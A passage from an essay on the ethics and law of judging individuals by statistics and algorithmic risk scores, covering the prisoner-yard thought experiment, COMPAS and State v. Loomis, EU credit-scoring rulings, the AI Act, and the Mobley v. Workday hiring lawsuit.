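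Enoch, Spectre and Fisher don't think courts should insist on knowledge for its own sake. They ask whether you would rather your children live under a legal system with better-founded verdicts or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and they expect you to choose the second. They object that statistical evidence weakens the incentive to obey the law. A prisoner who knows he will be convicted for being in the yard has less reason to stand aside while others break the law.

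Risk scores have the same defect among people with identical records. If 100 defendants score 70% and 30 of them will not reoffend, those 30 have the same score as the 70 who will. Scores are better than the yard statistics at distinguishing between groups, because people who score 20% do reoffend less often than people who score 70%.

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, replies that evidence can track the truth over many cases even if it doesn't in a single one. Doctors judge a test by the share of ill people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. The rule "convict anyone who was in the yard" detects all 99 attackers but doesn't clear the one innocent prisoner. If the police had also suspected the 9,900 people in the nearby town, the same rule would clear 9,900 of 9,901 innocent people. Whether statistical evidence can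 separate the guilty from the innocent therefore depends partly on whom the police initially suspected.

This answers the claim that statistics can't track the truth, but it doesn't help Hank. Adding the townspeople leaves his probability of guilt at 99%, and still nobody can tell him from the man who stood aside. Chiao accepts that a rule shouldn't be credited for clearing people who were never really in question. On this view, the court has to compare 99 correct convictions and one wrong one with letting everybody go, and decide how bad each kind of error is.

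That comparison can be put in a formula. If convicting an innocent person is C times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and p is the probability of guilt, convicting does less expected harm when

p / (1 − p) > C.

For Hank the left side is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Using his ratio, C is 10, so the formula supports convicting Hank. But real risk scores are much weaker than the evidence against him. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, cites an audit in which only 20% of the people COMPAS rated as likely to be arrested again for violence actually were. For them the left side is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. So even someone who cares only about accuracy over many cases has no reason to treat such a score like proof of guilt.

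A bail hearing is different, as Chiao points out, because the court has to establish that the defendant poses a risk, not that he will commit a crime. A statistic can be direct evidence of a risk. But a person belongs to many groups, and his apparent risk depends on which one the court uses. In one American case, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi smuggled on eight trips, although customs officers caught him only on the last. The prosecution used the average amounts seized from other couriers at the same airport who smuggled by the same method. The appeals court rejected this because the figures described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. The trial court could also have compared him with couriers who, like him, worked as toll collectors, and the statistics don't determine which comparison is right.

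### Evidence that comes from what the person did

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the yard statistics lack the right causal connection to Hank. A witness accuses him because she saw him hit the guard, whereas the statistics don't come from anything he in particular did. Chiao objects that if Hank had stood aside too, the figure would have been 98 in 100, so his action did affect it. A defender of Thomson can answer that the connection must lead back to Hank, and that a total of 99 doesn't lead back to him.

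Predictions raise a further problem, because a crime that hasn't happened yet can't have caused any evidence. But the evidence and the crime can have a common cause. If a man buys a weapon and names his victim, his plan explains both the purchase and any later attack. Lasting habits can similarly explain both previous convictions and a later crime. The arrest rate in his neighbourhood, however, mostly reflects what other people did. The causal account therefore doesn't rule out all risk scores, but it counts against using some of the facts they rely on.

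Schmidt and colleagues raise a practical objection to both accounts. Suppose a normally reliable witness testifies that Hank is guilty, but she is mistaken. Her testimony fails both tests, because his guilt did not cause it and she gave it even though he was innocent. The judge would therefore have to know whether Hank was guilty before knowing whether the testimony was the right kind of evidence.

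They prefer Martin Smith's proposal that evidence supports a claim in the right way if we would need an explanation should the claim turn out to be false. If a video shows Hank hitting the guard and he didn't do it, something unusual must have happened, such as somebody tampering with the recording. But if he turns out to be the one prisoner who stood aside, there is nothing to explain, since it had to be somebody. Risk scores fail this test. When a defendant with a score of 70% stays out of trouble, that needs no special explanation, because three in ten such people do.

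Schmidt and colleagues argue that some evidence from software can be about the individual in Smith's sense, even though it is a probability. In 2016 an American court convicted Martell Chubbs of murder after a program called TrueAllele calculated a very high probability that DNA from the crime scene was his. They have a good case, because somebody left the DNA, and if it wasn't the defendant, one would want to know why his profile matches. A critic can reply that a coincidental match at a known rate needs no more explanation than one innocent man in the yard. If one person in ten million has a given profile, a country of 80 million will contain about eight people with it. The reply is weaker when the profile is so rare that nobody else is likely to have it.

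Software doesn't always produce bare statistics. A DNA program analyses something that one person left behind, whereas a risk score is based on what happened to other people with similar records. But evidence can be about one person without involving any understanding of them, as with a DNA match, which contains nothing about why anyone did anything.

### Respect for a person's choices

Another explanation is that judging people by statistics ignores their capacity to decide for themselves what to do. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it unjust to detain someone based on a prediction, however accurate, because this denies the person's claim to equal respect as an individual.

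Benjamin Eidelson has worked out an account of what such respect requires, which Sabera summarises in *Beyond "Fairness"* as two conditions. The first is to treat a person's past decisions as their own, and the second is to recognise that people can reflect on their inclinations and act differently in future. Eidelson allows the use of statistics that draw on relevant facts about people's choices and leave room for those people to change. He also doesn't require anyone to go to unreasonable lengths to gather individual evidence.

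Many risk assessments do badly by this standard. The fullest version of COMPAS covers whether a defendant's parents separated and whether relatives committed crimes, neither of which the defendant chose. A score based only on the defendant's own convictions does better on the first condition, but it may fail the second if a court treats the past as determining what the person will do.

Predicting what people will do is arguably not disrespectful. A friend can expect you to keep a promise without denying that you could break it. Jorgensen accepts that prediction may be harmless in itself but objects to using it to justify harm. Before harming someone, we should be confident enough in our judgment that a new fact wouldn't easily change it. A score based on a few facts about a defendant doesn't provide that confidence, since one conversation might reveal that he has moved away from the people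 he used to steal with.

How a prediction is used matters as well as the evidence behind it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health services vaccinated people with lung disease early because they were in greater danger on average. Few patients would have felt insulted by this, since it helped them and didn't criticize their choices. Refusing someone a loan lies somewhere between a vaccination and a prison sentence. The bank doesn't accuse the applicant of anything, but it disadvantages them because of what other borrowers did.

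Sabera concludes from Eidelson's conditions that algorithmic predictions should never justify punishment or policing, though governments may use algorithms to find the causes of crime and design policies to address them. Sabera would still let the state detain dangerous people before they do harm in rare cases where their own actions justify serious suspicion, and points out that preparing an armed robbery is often already a crime.

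### Predictors that people can foresee and avoid

Jorgensen takes a different view of the right to be treated as an individual. It is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, and the wrongdoing of some people doesn't justify imposing extra costs on others who resemble them. A criminal court or police force may therefore use a predictor only on three conditions:

- People can deliberately control whether the predictor applies to them.
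- They can find out that the authorities use it, and roughly how.
- Any extra burden they can't avoid is outweighed by benefits to those same people.

The two-fact formula that matched COMPAS fails the first condition, since nobody can control their age. Neighbourhood, income and education fail it too, because many people have little chance of changing them. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs, could pass.

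A common objection is that people who know the predictors will game them. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only if the predictor is easy to change and changing it doesn't affect the outcome that matters. Students who practise for a law school admission test get better scores, but they also get better at the reasoning law school requires. Similarly, when the police watch for purchases of explosives, they do some good if this deters someone from buying them.

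The view is hard to apply. Sabera points out that someone from a poor area with many arrests is more likely to have friends with criminal records, even though a person's friends may seem to be a matter of choice. Jorgensen thinks the conditions rule out most current uses of prediction against street crime, but might permit it against financial fraud, where suspects are usually well off and extra scrutiny does them little harm. This seems backwards to Sabera, because fraudsters would face closer scrutiny and harsher punishment than violent offenders. That objection is fair when applied to longer sentences for fraud, but weaker when applied to choosing whose accounts to audit.

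*Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) also argues for limiting the facts that can count towards punishment, so that punishment responds to what people do when they have real options. Parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can currently raise a person's risk score. Leaving them out might make the score less accurate, which anyone who cares only about the number of correct predictions would have to regard as a loss.

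This approach requires a different kind of understanding from the one people usually find lacking in algorithms. The defendant has to be able to understand the rule, but the court needn't know what matters to the defendant. SCHUFA's published table of points would meet much of that requirement if it applied to crime, while a neural network's 1,024 numbers would not. Consumers can look up in the table how a third inquiry from an online shop will affect their score.

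### Judges generalise too

Human judgement may be no fairer to individuals than statistical prediction. Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, a judge follows an algorithm that weighs the defendant's age, sex and alleged crime. In the other, a judge considers the defendant's behaviour in court, criminal record, lack of a steady job and drug problem, and orders detention. The second judge also relies on generalisations about what people with unstable jobs or drug problems tend to do. The main difference is that researchers have tested the algorithm's generalisations, while the judge's come from personal experience. Even believing an eyewitness depends on a generalisation about how well people recognise faces.

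Courts also have to generalise to treat similar cases alike. A lawyer who cites the sentence from an earlier case is asking the judge to compare two offenders in a few respects and ignore the rest.

The comparison shows that nobody can judge people without generalising, but the two hearings still differ. A judge can ask the defendant why he lost his job and learn that the factory closed. An algorithm that records only whether he is unemployed can't use that answer. Meehl's broken-leg example illustrates the same difference. But the judge has this advantage only by asking. A judge who glances at the file and detains every unemployed defendant is applying a crude, untested formula.

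Adding a judge to an algorithm can make decisions worse. Jorgensen warns against telling judges that a high score is enough to justify a harsh decision but isn't required for one. Judges could then act on the algorithm's biases when the score is high and on their own when it is low.

Requiring individual evidence can also protect institutions from challenges by the people they judge. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented statistics showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than those who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court voted five to four to reject his claim because the figures did not show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

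### Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known ruling on risk scores concerns Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court convicted in 2013 of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score denied him an individualised sentence, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

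In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Reports that contain a score must warn judges of its weaknesses, including that it can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The court accepted the use of sex as a factor in the scores because leaving it out would make predictions less accurate for both men and women.

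Loomis still did not get to see the formula. The court thought it was enough that he could check his own answers to the questionnaire and that outside studies had tested the scores. It upheld his sentence because the trial judge had said that other factors independently supported it. That is a weak safeguard, since a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other reasons for the same sentence. But the court did recognise that a person's sentence should depend on more than the group he belongs to, and it made a human judge responsible for ensuring this.

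### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

With a few exceptions, the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, forbids decisions that seriously affect a person if they rest only on automated processing. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the result.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether these rules cover a credit bureau that only supplies a score. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it refused to reveal its weights. SCHUFA argued that the bank makes the decision. The court saw that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the rules, because the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate. So it ruled in 2023 that a decisive score counts as an automated decision.

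A second case settled what people must be told about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but the court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show them to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

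Such an explanation answers a "what if things had been different?" question about the score. James Woodward connects questions of this kind with understanding. But the customer might learn that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract without learning whether staying there would have made her any more likely to pay her bill, which the company needn't know either.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

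The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk many systems that score people, including those for creditworthiness, hiring and parts of education and policing. Developers will have to make these systems appropriately accurate and design them so that trained people can oversee them and disregard their output. When a decision seriously affects someone, the Act also entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some areas, including credit and hiring, and to August 2028 in others.

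Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban comes close to the philosophers' objection, since the Act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. It doesn't cover software that helps an investigator assess someone's part in a crime when verifiable facts already connect the person to it.

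### Mobley v. Workday

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of a score, so rejected job applicants have turned to discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him. Some applicants received rejections within hours, which they take as a sign that no person read their applications.

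His own suspicion rests partly on statistics. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would receive no offer. But chances differ greatly between jobs and applicants, and we can't tell from such a run of rejections whether the cause was software, prejudice or competition.

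The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed the case to continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday replied that its technology considers only qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. A gap in employment could plausibly predict performance and also be the result of an illness, which the software has no way to check.

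The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday responded on 10 November by opposing those classes and seeking to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in that group. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

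Workday's position resembles Georgia's in the McCleskey case, because Workday demands evidence about each applicant. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped 1.5 million women from suing together, partly because company-wide statistics did not show that each of them had suffered discrimination. Applicants who don't know whether a program scored them can hardly provide such evidence on their own. If courts require it, applicants could not use group statistics to challenge their screening, even though employers could use such statistics to screen them.

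### What each rule requires

| | Accuracy | Reasons | Human review | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* | Warnings about known weaknesses | The judge needs grounds besides the score | Yes, the judge decides | The defendant's answers and score, but not the formula |
| EU credit-scoring rulings | Not at issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Trained people oversee the system | Complaint to a regulator |
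| US discrimination law, as in *Mobley* | Indirectly, if an employer has to show that a test is relevant to the job | No | No | By suing |

None of these requirements guarantees that anybody understands the person. Suppose a bank turns down the man with €300,000 and a SCHUFA score of 695. Requiring scores to be accurate wouldn't help him if the score predicts well. If he had a right to reasons, he would learn which of the twelve criteria lowered his score, so somebody would have to understand the score. On review, a bank employee could approve the loan just by looking at his savings, without any insight into his life.

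His right to state his point of view comes closest to requiring empathic understanding. He could explain why he moved house and why he buys so much on account, and a reviewer who took this seriously would have to consider how those choices looked to him. The GDPR entitles him to explain this to a person, but it can't ensure that the person will understand his reasons.
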